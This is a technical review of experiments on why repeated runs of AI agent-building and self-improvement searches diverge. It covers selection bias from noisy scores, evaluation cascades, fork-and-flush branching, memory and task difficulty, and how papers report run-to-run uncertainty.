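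Every scaffold used the small model GPT-4.1-nano, with at most ten calls per question. Meta Agent Search ran for 30 rounds and could evaluate up to 90 scaffolds, counting repeat evaluations after repairs. ShinkaEvolve evaluated about 60 scaffolds, and random sampling evaluated 50. The development set was the 30 questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with three attempts at each, and the test set was the 2025 examination.

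All three selected scaffolds lost more than 10% in accuracy between the development score and the test. Two hand-made scaffolds, which ask the model the same question five or ten times and take a majority vote, lost only about 5%, and both did better on the test than any scaffold the searches had found. The 2025 questions are probably harder, which would explain why accuracy fell for every scaffold. The majority-vote scaffolds were not picked from dozens of candidates for their high scores, so selection bias had not inflated their development scores.

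Gideoni and colleagues then scored the selected scaffolds ten times on both exams. On the 2024 questions, the new averages were lower than the scores that got the scaffolds selected. This is cleaner evidence of lucky selection than the fall on the test set, because the questions were the same, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the lower scores.

Selecting lucky candidates would also produce an effect of about the right size. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the noise SD of a majority-vote scaffold to 0.5 points would take more than 60 attempts per question, which implies an SD of at least 2.2 points with three attempts. The best of 50 equally good scaffolds would then score about 5 points above its true accuracy. This is close to the extra fall, if the reported percentages are points of accuracy.

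After ten scorings, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and the randomly sampled one were indistinguishable. A single scoring of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 0.49 probability of beating a single scoring of the other. This compares two finished scaffolds, not repeated searches. The methods also used different models to write the scaffolds, so it is hard to attribute the result to the search procedures. Poor setup of ShinkaEvolve is an unlikely explanation, since its first author, Robert Lange, helped with its runs.

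Noise can't be the only reason elaborate searches did no better than random sampling. In the same paper, random sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimization problems where the scores had little noise. Exact scoring doesn't make searches repeatable either. A program can check every answer exactly in the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, but ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in only one of three runs when the prompt contained little expert advice. With expert advice, it did so in all three runs.

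Gideoni and colleagues recommend basing final results on at least 300 scored questions, for instance ten attempts at each of 30, and reporting 95% confidence intervals. To choose among candidates, they recommend an "evaluation cascade", which scores every candidate with a few attempts and then rescores the most promising ones with more. When they added this to random sampling, the selected scaffold beat all the others from the searches and roughly equalled the ten-vote majority scaffold.

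They also propose choosing the candidate most likely to beat all the others in a single scoring, instead of the one with the highest mean. Their example compares a scaffold that always scores 20% with one that scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% otherwise. The first usually wins, but the second has a higher mean, 20.8%, so it is still the better choice for someone who wants the most questions answered in the long run.

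### Keeping the test set out of the search

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI in which a coding agent, the builder, improves another agent. The builder starts with a working agent and may request up to eight evaluations. The system saves every edit as a separate version and blocks access to the test tasks. At the end, it selects the version with the best validation score. It runs the test set only twice, once on the original agent and once on the selected version. Ursekar and colleagues say this stops builders from fitting their search to the test.

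Scoring the selected version on new tasks prevents an inflated report, because its luck on the validation tasks doesn't carry over. In one example, a builder raised an agent's validation score on mathematics problems from 0.78 to 0.92, but the score on 486 test problems did not show the improvement. The validation set had only 60 problems, and the original agent averaged 0.87 in the study. Noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.04, so both validation scores could be chance deviations from about 0.87.

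But the builder chooses which version to deliver before the test is run, so the test can't change that choice. For a customer-service task, the validation set had only 20 cases. If one version solves 55% of such cases and another 45%, the worse one could score higher on 20 cases about a quarter of the time. The test would then give an unbiased estimate of the worse version's accuracy. Three runs of one builder on this task averaged 0.51. The best scored 0.72, so the other two averaged about 0.41, barely above the starting agent's 0.38. Poor selection may have contributed to this spread, but the runs may also have produced very different candidates.

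Two of the five tasks also depart from the protocol. For a science exam with too few questions to split three ways, the system selected versions by their training scores. For GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, the validation set was also the final test, so the results may still include some selection bias. If the system chose among eight equally good versions with accuracies in this range, selection bias would raise the chosen version's score by at most about 5 to 7 points. That could explain the smaller gains on GAIA but not the largest, from 0.07 to 0.26.

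A small sample can also mislead a builder while it is working. In a separate experiment with command-line tasks, one builder tested its agent on 20 tasks, and the agent solved nine, or 45%. On all 89 tasks, the finished agent solved 27, or 30%, the same number as the agent the builder had started with. Ursekar and colleagues ran each builder three times per task in their main study, but acknowledge that this doesn't capture the noise in evaluation. They recommend scoring each version of an agent several times.

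Even a clean test score describes only the agent that one search produced. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, distinguish this score from the average result of repeated searches. Their statistical method starts from the shortlist of a finished search and estimates how uncertain its score is on new tasks, so it doesn't measure the variation between searches.

### What it costs to choose better

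A builder can choose better by using a larger development set, scoring the finalists a second time, or running a race that drops weak candidates early. The table compares these options using the invented example, with one candidate at 0.50 and 59 at 0.40. Each stage uses new, equally hard problems, and only the last stage decides the winner. An attempt is one candidate trying one problem, and the chances are approximate.

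| How the builder scores 60 candidates | Attempts | Different problems | Chance of picking the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on 30 problems | 1,800 | 30 | 13% |
| Race: all on 10, best 20 on 30, best 5 on 120 | 1,800 | 160 | 31% |
| All on 54 | 3,240 | 54 | 23% |
| All on 30, best 12 on 120 | 3,240 | 150 | 42% |
| All on 120 | 7,200 | 120 | 47% |
| All on 480 | 28,800 | 480 | 97% |

The race more than doubles the chance of success for the same number of attempts, because it uses few of them on candidates that are unlikely to win. Scoring the finalists again gives nearly the same chance as scoring every candidate on 120 problems, with less than half as many attempts. Gideoni and colleagues estimate a similar saving of about half when a cascade rescores only the best fifth of candidates. Racing and rescoring both need more distinct problems than the smallest plan, and a builder that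 has only 30 would have to repeat them. Both methods can also drop the best candidate in the first stage, and later scoring cannot recover it.

These plans assume that all the candidates exist at once, as they do in random sampling. A builder that improves one agent step by step has to decide whether to accept each new version as it arrives. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test for this decision that can stop early. The test runs the old and new versions on the same problems and ignores those on which both succeed or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version succeeds, and halves it whenever only the old one does. It accepts the new version once the stake reaches 20. If the new version is no better, the probability of accepting it is at most 5%, however often the builder checks the result.

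Shawn tested the stricter rule on small Qwen2.5 models that start with one deliberately harmful instruction, so that removing it is a large, known improvement. With the largest model, the ordinary rule, which keeps every change that scores better on 40 problems, raised accuracy by an average of 0.54, with an SD of 0.30 over five runs. It sometimes accepted a harmful change that ruined a run. The stricter rule raised accuracy by an average of 0.74, with an SD of 0.04, and used about 18% fewer evaluations. This suggests that better selection can remove much of the variance between runs, at least when one obvious improvement is available.

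Strict rules can reject too many small improvements. The stake needs at least eight successes to reach 20, and more after any failure, but a small set of problems rarely provides that many. When Shawn made the harmful instruction milder, the strict rule gained 0.14 and the ordinary one 0.18. Hu and Tang tested other strict rules over complete runs with 16 items, and none reliably beat the ordinary rule. One rule, which chose the best candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half, ended 1.6 points lower on average, with a standard error of 1.2. A conventional significance test lost 7 to 12 points of the gain on question sorting.

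Larger validation sets improved results only sometimes in experiments that gave two published prompt optimizers either 16 or 256 validation items. MIPROv2 chooses from a set of instructions that it writes in advance, and its gain on question sorting rose from 5.8 points with 16 items to 11.4 with 256. GEPA keeps writing new instructions until its budget runs out, and it gained about 19 points with either set. Its budget allowed 91 candidates with 16 items but only 9 with 256, and the wider search apparently made up for less reliable selection with the smaller set.

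A measure that needs a smaller budget can correct the reported gain, but it doesn't change which instruction the loop selects. Hu and Tang scored the first and final instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used, which took a tenth of the budget of a loop with 16 items. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

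## Experiments on why runs diverge: early ideas, inherited context and task difficulty

Lucky development scores can make runs diverge, but runs also diverge when the grader always gives the same work the same score. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research studied 13 long tasks with such graders. They measured how far apart repeated runs ended, then changed what the builder inherits from its past to see whether this affected the results.

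### Eight runs that stayed apart

One task, p171, comes from the programming contest site AtCoder. The agent writes a program and can submit it for a score as often as it likes. Eight runs of one agent, all using the model GPT-5.6-terra, started with the same instructions. Each could spend about $100 on the model, and a typical run took 80 hours, mostly because the agent's own programs took so long to run. The best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0. Each run's score improved and then levelled off for long stretches, and the gaps between runs stayed wide even as the agents spent more.

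Scoring noise and early stopping cannot explain these gaps, because the grader is exact and the harness prompted agents to keep working whenever they stopped.

To see whether the runs were using different methods, Cai and colleagues drew a map of the submitted programs in four steps:

1. They took up to 51 different submissions from each run, evenly spaced over its length.
2. A language model rewrote each program as a description of its algorithm, data structures and numerical settings. The description leaves out names and formatting, so that two programs don't look alike just because one began as a copy of the other.
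3. The same model compared the descriptions in threes and judged whether program A works more like program B or program C. Most maps rest on 6,375 such judgments.
4. A fitting procedure placed every program on a flat map so that the distances agree with as many judgments as possible.

On the p171 map, the programs from each run mostly lie close together, and the eight runs fall into five areas. Cai and colleagues call such an area an idea basin, a group of similar solutions that a run tends to stay in.

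They fitted the maps to four-fifths of the judgments and checked them against the rest. Over five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of these held-out judgments, where guessing would give 50%. A rule based only on which run each program came from agreed with 56%. That rule can decide a comparison only when exactly one of the two candidates shares a run with program A, so its low score doesn't contradict the claim that runs stay in one area. A second fitting procedure reached 83% and produced similar areas with blurrier boundaries.

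The 85% shows that the maps represent the model's judgments well, but those judgments could still be wrong, and the same model wrote the descriptions. The clustering procedure would have divided the map into areas even if there had been no natural groups. Since a builder usually edits its latest version, successive programs would lie close together in almost any search, including a successful one.

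The maps are more informative when compared with the runs' scores. On another contest task, AHC014, the two best runs share one area and all the others are in a second. On a scheduling task where the runs scored about equally well, the areas overlap and the runs move freely between them, so Cai and colleagues draw no conclusions about basins there. The maps also fit Lim and colleagues' finding that agents working on post-training almost never changed strategy between experiments. But a run may stay with one method because no better one is available, and we can't tell from a map whether that is the reason or the run is stuck.

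### Branching and clearing the conversation

The method that Cai and colleagues call fork-and-flush interrupts the builder on a fixed schedule:

1. Four agents start separately, each with about 6% of the total budget. The one with the highest score becomes the leader, and the program discards the others.
2. The leader works alone until the run has spent a third of its budget.
3. The program makes four copies of the leader's workspace and gives each to an agent with an empty conversation. These agents can see the files but not the discussion that led to them. Each again gets about 6% of the budget.
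4. The agent with the highest score becomes the new leader and works alone. At two-thirds of the budget the program branches once more, and the last leader spends whatever remains.

If those marks count all spending, the branches use about 72% of the budget, and most of that goes to work the program discards. The line of work that is kept to the end gets less than half of the total budget.

Cai and colleagues compared this with a single run that had the whole budget and with best-of-4, in which four runs had a quarter each. They repeated the new method five times on most tasks. The table gives the mean and SD for seven of the 13 tasks and the average over all of them:

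| Task | What the agent has to do | Single run | Best-of-4 | Fork-and-flush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polyomino | Pack shapes into a small rectangle | 88.6 ± 5.0 | 90.7 ± 3.9 | 94.4 ± 0.6 |
| p171 | Contest problem | 84.3 ± 13.3 | 88.9 ± 8.6 | 92.8 ± 3.4 |
| Borden-inv | Locate a source of groundwater pollution | 64.6 ± 18.1 | 76.5 ± 9.5 | 85.9 ± 5.5 |
| LLM-SQL | Reorder a table so that a model can reuse earlier work | 26.90 ± 0.18 | 26.93 ± 0.21 | 27.04 ± 0.01 |
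| AHC014 | Contest problem | 23.7 ± 9.2 | 20.7 ± 3.4 | 57.5 ± 29.4 |
| order-add | Find a good order for 1,000 items | 24.6 ± 4.5 | 26.2 ± 1.2 | 49.5 ± 13.6 |
| LWE-rec | Recover 200 encrypted secrets | 155.3 ± 2.4 | 141.1 ± 10.3 | 144.6 ± 9.3 |
| All 13, rescaled | | 0.47 ± 0.26 | 0.54 ± 0.21 | 0.78 ± 0.16 |

The last row rescales each task's scores so that the worst run gets 0 and the best gets 1. Fork-and-flush has the highest mean on 12 of the 13 tasks. Cai and colleagues describe the overall result as a 66% improvement over a single run, but that percentage depends on which score is set to zero. Rescaling also gives the 0.14-point gain on LLM-SQL about the same weight as a doubled score on another task.

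The average SD fell as the mean rose. Any selection would produce some of that fall, because the best of four independent draws from a normal distribution has about 70% of the SD of a single draw.

On three tasks, however, the SD grew. On AHC014 and order-add the mean at least doubled, and the SD grew even relative to the mean. This can happen when a task has one much better approach that each run either finds or misses, as in the power-grid task in AGENT4SCI. If a method raises the chance of finding it from 10% to 50%, the SD rises from 0.3 to 0.5 of the gap between the two approaches. A further rise from 50% to 90% brings the SD back down to 0.3. AHC014 seems to be at the stage where a better chance of finding the approach still raises the SD. Its large SD also makes the mean of 57.5 uncertain, and five development runs with the same schedule averaged only 41.0.

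On LWE-rec, the SD grew while the mean fell. The score is the number of secrets recovered, so an uninterrupted run may keep adding to its score, which would put a method that discards half of its work at a disadvantage. Best-of-4, which discards three-quarters, did slightly worse still.

The same exact grader is used to guide the search, choose the branches and produce the final result, which is the highest score that any version reached. Because the grader is exact, noise can't inflate that result. This is fine for a packing problem, where the score is the goal itself. But most of the tasks appear to have no separate final test, so the results don't show whether the advantage would carry over to new problems. In the flight-delay study, the ranking of scripts on one year's flights predicted their ranking on the next year's rather poorly. If the development score were noisy, fork-and-flush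 could also favour a lucky candidate each time it chose among four, which it does three times in every run.

### What each half of the method contributes

On 11 of the tasks, Cai and colleagues also tested branching and clearing separately:

| At each interruption | Rescaled average | Tasks with a higher mean than the single run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes (single run) | 0.45 | |
| One agent continues with an empty conversation | 0.55 | 6 of 11 |
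| Four agents continue with the old conversation | 0.57 | 10 of 11 |
| Four agents continue with empty conversations | 0.71 | 10 of 11 |

The two halves have similar averages, but branching alone was more reliable, helping on every task except LWE-rec. Clearing alone gave less consistent results, and its average comes largely from two big gains. It raised order-add from 24.6 to 40.7 and the contest problem p150 from 123.5 to 160.8, well above the full method's result on p150. However, it lowered p171 from 84.3 to 79.7.

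The last two rows show the effect of the inherited conversation most directly, because the branching is the same in both. Clearing the conversation raised the mean on nine of the 11 tasks, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if clearing made no difference. This is good evidence that something in the conversation makes builders perform worse. Cai and colleagues think it is the earlier reasoning, which leads the agent back to the same ideas. Another possible explanation is the budget, which counts the text a model reads as well as the text it writes. Each step uses more of the budget when the conversation is long, so an agent that starts with an empty one can probably do more work.

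One run on the polyomino task shows a change of method directly. When the program branched late in this run, three of the four agents stayed very close to the leader's solution. The fourth agent's first submission jumped 43 times the typical distance between successive submissions in ordinary runs, as measured on the map. No single run had moved more than 4.4 times that distance after the first quarter of its budget. The fourth agent won and finished at 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median single run. With the second fitting procedure, the jump shrinks to 10 times the typical distance but is still by far the largest.

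Three agents stayed where they were, which suggests that the files alone can keep a builder on an old idea. Other runs improved after branching without moving to a new area, so escaping a basin isn't the only way the method helps.

Cai and colleagues tried out their schedules on six of the 13 tasks, but this doesn't seem to have made the method look better than it is. In the ablation, the average gain over a single run is about 0.26 on five "original" tasks, probably the ones used in development, and, by subtraction, about the same on the other six tasks in the ablation.

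The researchers first planned to branch a run only when it stopped improving. In 15 of 25 trial runs, the budget ran out before this rule took effect, partly because even tiny gains counted as improvement. A builder can therefore appear to make progress for days while it only refines a mediocre idea.

### How much of its past should a builder see?

El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) had already found that a builder can do worse with more of its history. In *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, they repeated the kind of search that Meta Agent Search performs and varied which earlier designs the model sees before it writes the next. In one condition it sees all of them, as in the original method. In another it sees only the seven hand-made agents that every search starts with. In the third it sees the seven best designs so far. The table gives the accuracy of the selected agent on held-out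 questions, averaged over three searches, with what are presumably SDs in brackets:

| Questions | Best hand-made agent | Model sees no earlier designs of its own | Model sees the best seven | Model sees all designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 64.8 (1.3) | 72.6 (7.8) | 73.2 (5.1) | 71.9 (3.2) |
| School mathematics in several languages (MGSM) | 38.4 (2.8) | 51.8 (7.6) | 53.5 (2.0) | 41.2 (4.8) |
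| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 (2.3) | 67.8 (0.8) | 65.8 (3.3) | 66.2 (4.2) |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 30.0 (2.4) | 31.3 (0.0) | 28.5 (3.1) | 29.7 (2.7) |
| Average | 49.0 | 55.9 | 55.2 | 52.2 |

Showing all earlier designs did worse than showing none on all four sets of questions, but only the mathematics gap was large, at 10.6 points, or about twice its standard error. The other three averaged 1.3 points. El and colleagues prefer the best-seven version, which was slightly ahead on the development questions but no better than ignoring earlier designs on the held-out questions.

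The full history also made the searches less consistent in one respect. The average score of a search's 15 best agents on the mathematics development questions had an SD of 17.1 across the three searches with all designs in view, against 5.3 with none in view. The gap was wider on the science questions, at 13.2 against 0.6. SDs as large as those with all designs in view would arise if one of the three searches produced mostly failures. The score of each search's best agent varied much less, because it depends on finding only one good design.

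The longer prompt may simply have led to more broken or poorly written agents. Fixation on old ideas seems a less likely explanation. El and colleagues compared which questions the agents answered correctly and found the least overlap among agents designed with the full history. Their measure tends to make weak agents look different from one another, which accounts for some of this, but if the long list of designs had kept the model on one idea, the agents should have looked more alike.

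A third experiment gave the opposite result. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on long optimization tasks, all in Claude Code. Near the middle of a run, they saved the current solution and let the agent continue normally. They also started a fresh agent from the same solution, after erasing the conversation, the notes and the comments in the code. When they compared the next version from each on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent that kept its memory scored 0.036 higher with Claude Opus 4.7 and 0.145 higher with LongCat-2.0. Only Kimi-K2.7-Code did slightly worse on average with its memory, though the memory helped on 17 tasks and hurt on 10.

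The records show that memory usually helps because the agent doesn't repeat failures it remembers and can reuse settings that took hours to find. In fewer cases, Li and colleagues saw an agent with memory hold on to a wrong conclusion or keep refining a solution that could no longer be improved.

These findings are compatible with fork-and-flush, because Li and colleagues erased the notes as well as the conversation and looked only at the next version, while Cai and colleagues kept the files and gave each branch time to develop. Selecting the best branch also makes variation more valuable. The best of four is about one SD above the average, so a fresh start that lowers the average branch by 5 points but raises the SD among branches by more than 5 will usually still produce a better winner. Someone who can run only one continuation would usually do better to keep the memory.

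Short summaries may offer a compromise. Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and gave them to the same model on other tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 13 of 57 runs scored zero without the lessons, and none did with them. The lessons were to check constraints, verify results and undo bad changes, so they mainly prevented the kind of severe failure that causes much of the spread in agent building. For all three models tested this way, the summaries worked better than access to the complete files of the earlier task. But summaries can also mislead an agent, as when Opus 4.7 spent six rounds applying a caching trick from one task to another where the inputs hardly ever repeated.

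### Do the first ideas decide the result?

If a builder tends to stay with its early ideas, a wider choice at the start should help. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested this on 22 Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. The agents, which ran on DeepSeek R1, draft up to five solutions before improving any of them. The experiment compared the normal prompts, which ask for varied drafts ranging from simple to advanced, with prompts that ask for similar ideas. With the prompts for similar ideas, the share of competitions in which the drafts used at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%, and the share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search method and 8.4 with the other.

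The experiment, with ten runs per condition, shows that the first ideas affect average success, but it doesn't measure the spread between runs. The altered prompts also left out the request for advanced solutions, so part of the loss in success may come from simpler ideas rather than less varied ones.

Comparisons between existing agents give less clear results. *FML-bench* (2025), which tested agents on a set of machine-learning research tasks, found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely did better. When the agent stayed the same and the model changed, how widely the agent explored didn't determine the outcome. A later study with the same name, *FML-bench* (2026), found no single search behaviour that determined the final result. One of its three best agents explored only modestly but found its first improvement fastest.

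A shared first idea doesn't guarantee similar results either. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that improves the training of a small language model. In one test, the agents couldn't see each other's work. Separate agents found the same large first improvement, halving the batch size, within two experiments. After that, the agents that made progress took different paths and ended with solutions that couldn't be combined. So runs can also diverge after the obvious step, when many smaller improvements look equally promising.

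Studies of much shorter jobs have found that runs diverge early. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated tasks that need several tool calls and found that 60% of first differences between runs came within the first two steps. Early steps need not be special to produce this result. If the risk of diverging were one in three at every step, 56% of pairs of runs would separate within two steps. Bjarnason and colleagues also showed that the wording of two runs nearly always differs almost at once, so an early difference can't by itself explain why some pairs end far apart and others don't.

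*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that a Llama model was 71.7% accurate on questions where its repeated runs diverged by the second step, and 85.8% accurate where they diverged later. The paper concludes that the first search query largely determines the course of a run. But hard questions could cause both the early divergence and the wrong answers, even if the first query did no harm.

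Asking a builder to think differently seems to have little effect on its own. In fork-and-flush, two of the four branches in each round were told to choose a fundamentally different approach. A branch with this instruction won 81 of 178 rounds (46%), close to the 50% expected if the instruction made no difference. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) tested a one-paragraph instruction to borrow mechanisms from other fields. The agent started combining mechanisms earlier, but it still stopped after one shallow attempt and its best results didn't improve.

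Timing may matter, though. Li and colleagues describe a harness that prompts the agent after every five new versions to consider whether progress has stalled and a larger change is needed. On one task, the agent then switched from Python to C, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68. This is one selected case, and the harness also had other new rules.

### Difficulty and the size of the spread

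Cai and colleagues propose task difficulty as a more general cause of variance. Every run succeeds on a task that is easy for the agent and fails on one that is far too hard, so runs should differ most at the limit of the agent's ability. They tested this on MAX-3-SAT, a standard puzzle that they could make as hard as they liked.

A MAX-3-SAT puzzle has $V$ true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause names a value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one of them has its named value. The aim is to choose values that leave as few clauses unsatisfied as possible. A random choice leaves each clause unsatisfied with probability 1/8, so with six clauses per variable, it leaves about $6V/8$ clauses unsatisfied.

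Three open-weight models, Qwen3.5 with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, worked on puzzles with 10 to 100,000 variables. If $u$ stands for the number of unsatisfied clauses, a run's attainment is

$$h=\frac{u_{\text{random}}-u_{\text{agent}}}{u_{\text{random}}-u_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $u_{\text{ref}}$ is the result of WalkSAT, a well-known search program that the experimenters restarted several times. Suppose guessing leaves 750 clauses unsatisfied and WalkSAT leaves 50. A run that leaves 400 has closed half of the gap, so its attainment is 0.5.

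For each model and puzzle size, Cai and colleagues made between 8 and 32 runs and calculated the mean and SD of attainment. The SD was near zero when the mean was very low or very high and largest in between, and all three models followed the same curve. A quadratic fitted to the results peaked at a mean of 0.497. They interpret this to mean that runs explore different idea basins at the limit of a model's ability.

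The shape of the curve is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the scale forces most of it. If attainment lies between 0 and 1, then $h^2$ is never larger than $h$. With a mean of $a$, this gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(h)=E[h^2]-a^2\;\le\; a-a^2=a(1-a)$$

so the SD can't exceed $\sqrt{a(1-a)}$. This limit is 0.3 at a mean of 0.1, rises to 0.5 at a mean of 0.5, and falls back to 0.3 at 0.9. The spread has to vanish at both ends whatever the cause of the differences. Any quadratic that is zero at 0 and at 1 peaks at exactly one half, so a peak at 0.497 adds almost nothing.

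The limit allows a large spread in the middle but doesn't require one. If every run closed half of the gap, the mean would be 0.5 and the SD zero. The experiment therefore shows that these models were inconsistent on puzzles of medium difficulty, but not why. If half of the runs had crashed or returned an unusable answer and the other half had matched WalkSAT, the SD would have reached its limit without the runs exploring different ideas. The three models would also share one curve, since the SD would depend only on the success rate. Sorting the runs at medium difficulty by the method they used would test the explanation better.

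Agent-building results confirm that a middling average score doesn't imply a large spread. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, Opus 4.6's SWE-bench agents and Opus 4.7's Terminal-Bench agents both averaged about 0.4, but the SD was roughly six times as large for the SWE-bench agents. The largest possible SD at that average is about 0.5. An average of 0.4 can mean that the builder reliably produces an agent that solves 40% of the tasks, or that it produces a good agent in some runs and a useless one in others. The average determines the spread only when every run either succeeds or fails outright.

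Ambiguous instructions are another possible cause of divergence. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, they reduced consistency more than any other factor the study examined, by 0.74 standard deviations on one measure, while difficulty had only a modest effect. The study used short tool-calling jobs, but open-ended instructions could have a similar effect on agent-building. The instruction to build the best possible agent has a clear goal and leaves nearly every design decision open.

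### Better models and harder tasks

A strong model can be very consistent on tasks it has mastered. In *CUA-Speedrun*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting five times on 50 desktop-computer tasks from OSWorld. Four runs scored 91.62% and one scored 87.62%, for a mean of 90.8% and an SD of 1.8 points. On 48 of the 50 tasks, all five runs got exactly the same score. The model succeeded on each of the other two tasks in four runs out of five, and the totals imply that both failures occurred in the same run.

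Repeating attempts therefore helped very little. A single attempt fully solved 87.2% of the tasks on average, and the best of five solved 88.0%. None of the five attempts fully solved any of the remaining tasks.

The agent did not repeat the same actions, though. On a spreadsheet task that involved cleaning up film titles, one run entered formulas for successive rows and needed seven rounds of actions. Another filled the whole column with one formula and needed two. All five runs got full marks. Runs can diverge a great deal without any variance in the results if many sequences of actions produce the same correct answer. A builder designing an agent has no single correct answer to reach, and two different approaches usually produce systems of different quality.

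These tasks were also short, at about 90 seconds each. On UNSATZ's equation-discovery tasks, GPT-6 Astra looked far less consistent. Of the systems it solved at least once, it solved only half every time. The reasoning settings may differ, but the contrast suggests that consistency depends on both the model and the task. On OSWorld2, a harder set of desktop tasks, the low setting scored only 68.2%. Aggarwal and colleagues report repeated runs only for the easier set, so the spread on the harder one is unknown.

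Stronger models also tend to be more consistent than weaker ones on the same long tasks. Li and colleagues ran each of their seven models three times on 36 tasks. The strongest, Opus 4.7, averaged 0.739 across all runs and 0.790 when only its best run on each task was counted. Every model scored at least 0.668 when only its best runs were counted, so the weakest, which averaged 0.502 across all runs, gained at least 0.166. Weak models could often reach a good solution but did so less regularly.

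If this continues, better models will remove much of the variance on today's tasks. On tasks where every run now fails, variance should first increase and then fall once most runs succeed. Cai and colleagues expect people to keep giving better models harder research problems, and the variance to move to new tasks rather than disappear. This seems reasonable, because a solved research problem is no longer of much interest.

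However, difficulty alone doesn't determine how much runs vary. When Li and colleagues moved Kimi-K2.7-Code from Claude Code to the harness made by Kimi's developer, its average score rose by 0.055, while no model's best-of-three score changed by more than 0.035 between harnesses. The tasks and the model were the same, so most of the gain probably came from fewer bad runs. Fork-and-flush also reduced the SD on ten of 13 tasks without a better model. Future builders could therefore be more consistent than present ones, even on tasks at the limit of their ability. Testing this would require repeating the same builds with successive models at several levels of difficulty.

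## How results are reported, and how they should be

Papers on AI agents that build or improve other systems differ in how much of the spread between runs they report. Some give one score per system, some give the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and a few repeat the whole search five times.

### From single runs to five full searches

Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, describe a coding agent that plans its own search for better programs and can look up every earlier attempt in a database. They tested it on 24 problems, including graphics-processor code and programming contests. Each entry in their main tables comes from a single run. They acknowledge this and advise caution about small margins. At reordering database tables, for example, their system scored 0.737 and CORAL, another agent-run search, scored 0.731.

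Single runs on many tasks can still support a general claim. AgentDiscover did better than CORAL on each of nine tasks, with both using the same model and the same amount of money. If the two systems were equally good, this would happen about once in 512 experiments. Three of the tasks are versions of one biology problem, so the results aren't fully independent, but they are good evidence of an overall advantage. They are much weaker evidence of the size of the advantage on any one task.

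*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 107 planning problems, such as routing freight or scheduling staff. An agent has 45 minutes to write a program that produces a plan, and a hidden checker tests whether the plan obeys the rules and measures how good it is. Of the fourteen combinations of model and harness, only the one with DeepSeek V4 Pro ran three times, and the main table gives the average of those runs. GPT-5.4 passed 38 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37 and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 35. By the ceiling formula given earlier, each count could have a noise SD of up to five tasks, so the order of these three is uncertain.

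Lu and colleagues and several other groups reported three runs with a standard deviation. In *MetaShare*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) describe a system that improves agents through repeated code changes and keeps a shared record of which changes helped and which hurt. They ran each of their own conditions five times, following the protocol of DGM-Hyperagents, the system they compare it with, and reported the median with a 95% bootstrap interval. Each run is a complete search from the same initial agent, so the spread covers everything that can differ between searches.

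To make a bootstrap interval, a program draws five scores at random from the five observed ones, allowing repeats, and records their median. It repeats this thousands of times and keeps the range that contains the middle 95% of the medians. With only five runs, this range extends from the lowest score to the highest. The lowest score fills at least three of the five places, and so becomes the median, in 5.8% of the draws, but the usual method cuts off only 2.5% at each end. For example, five MetaShare runs on a coding benchmark solved 54, 55, 55, 55 and 56 of 60 tasks, and the published interval is 0.900 to 0.933, which is 54 to 56 tasks.

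The range of five runs is a reasonable interval for the builder's true median. Each run has an even chance of landing above or below that median, so all five land on the same side with probability $2\times(1/2)^5$, or about 6%. The range therefore contains the true median about 94% of the time. With three runs this falls to 75%, and with six it rises to 97%. The calculation works for any smooth distribution of scores.

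Only some of MetaShare's comparisons use five new runs of both systems. Bhutani and colleagues ran the baseline in two of the five domains and used its published results in the other three. They also compare MetaShare's median of 0.917 on the 60 coding tasks with a score of 0.88 from a single run of another system, GEA. The gap is about two tasks, and they describe MetaShare as competitive with GEA rather than better.

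### What the plus-minus sign covers

Papers can use the same plus-minus notation for chance variation from which test questions were chosen, from repeated tests of one agent, or from repeated searches.

Hu and colleagues give 53.4 ± 3.5 for the best mathematics agent from their 2024 search. The margin is a 95% bootstrap interval on the test set, where the agent answered 800 questions once each. For a share $p$ of correct answers on $n$ questions, the standard formula gives a margin of

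$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.534\times0.466}{800}}=0.035$$

The limited number of questions therefore accounts for the whole 3.5 points. When El and colleagues later ran three searches of the same kind, the selected agents averaged only 41.2 on this benchmark. Differences in the set-up may explain part of the gap, but a reader could not have anticipated it from an interval over test questions.

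A margin of this kind can also be too narrow for the agent it describes. The graduate-level science test set had only 166 questions, and the agent answered each one five times. The margin in the reported result, 34.6 ± 3.2, is what the formula gives for 830 independent answers. But an agent that knows an answer will tend to get it right every time. If its five answers to each question were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 166 independent results, and the margin would be 7.2 points. The correct margin for new questions is probably between the two.

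| Source | What varies behind the figure | What the figure helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Test questions, for one finished agent | That agent's score on similar questions |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | Ten attempts at the same 500 tasks, for one finished agent | That agent's score on the same test |
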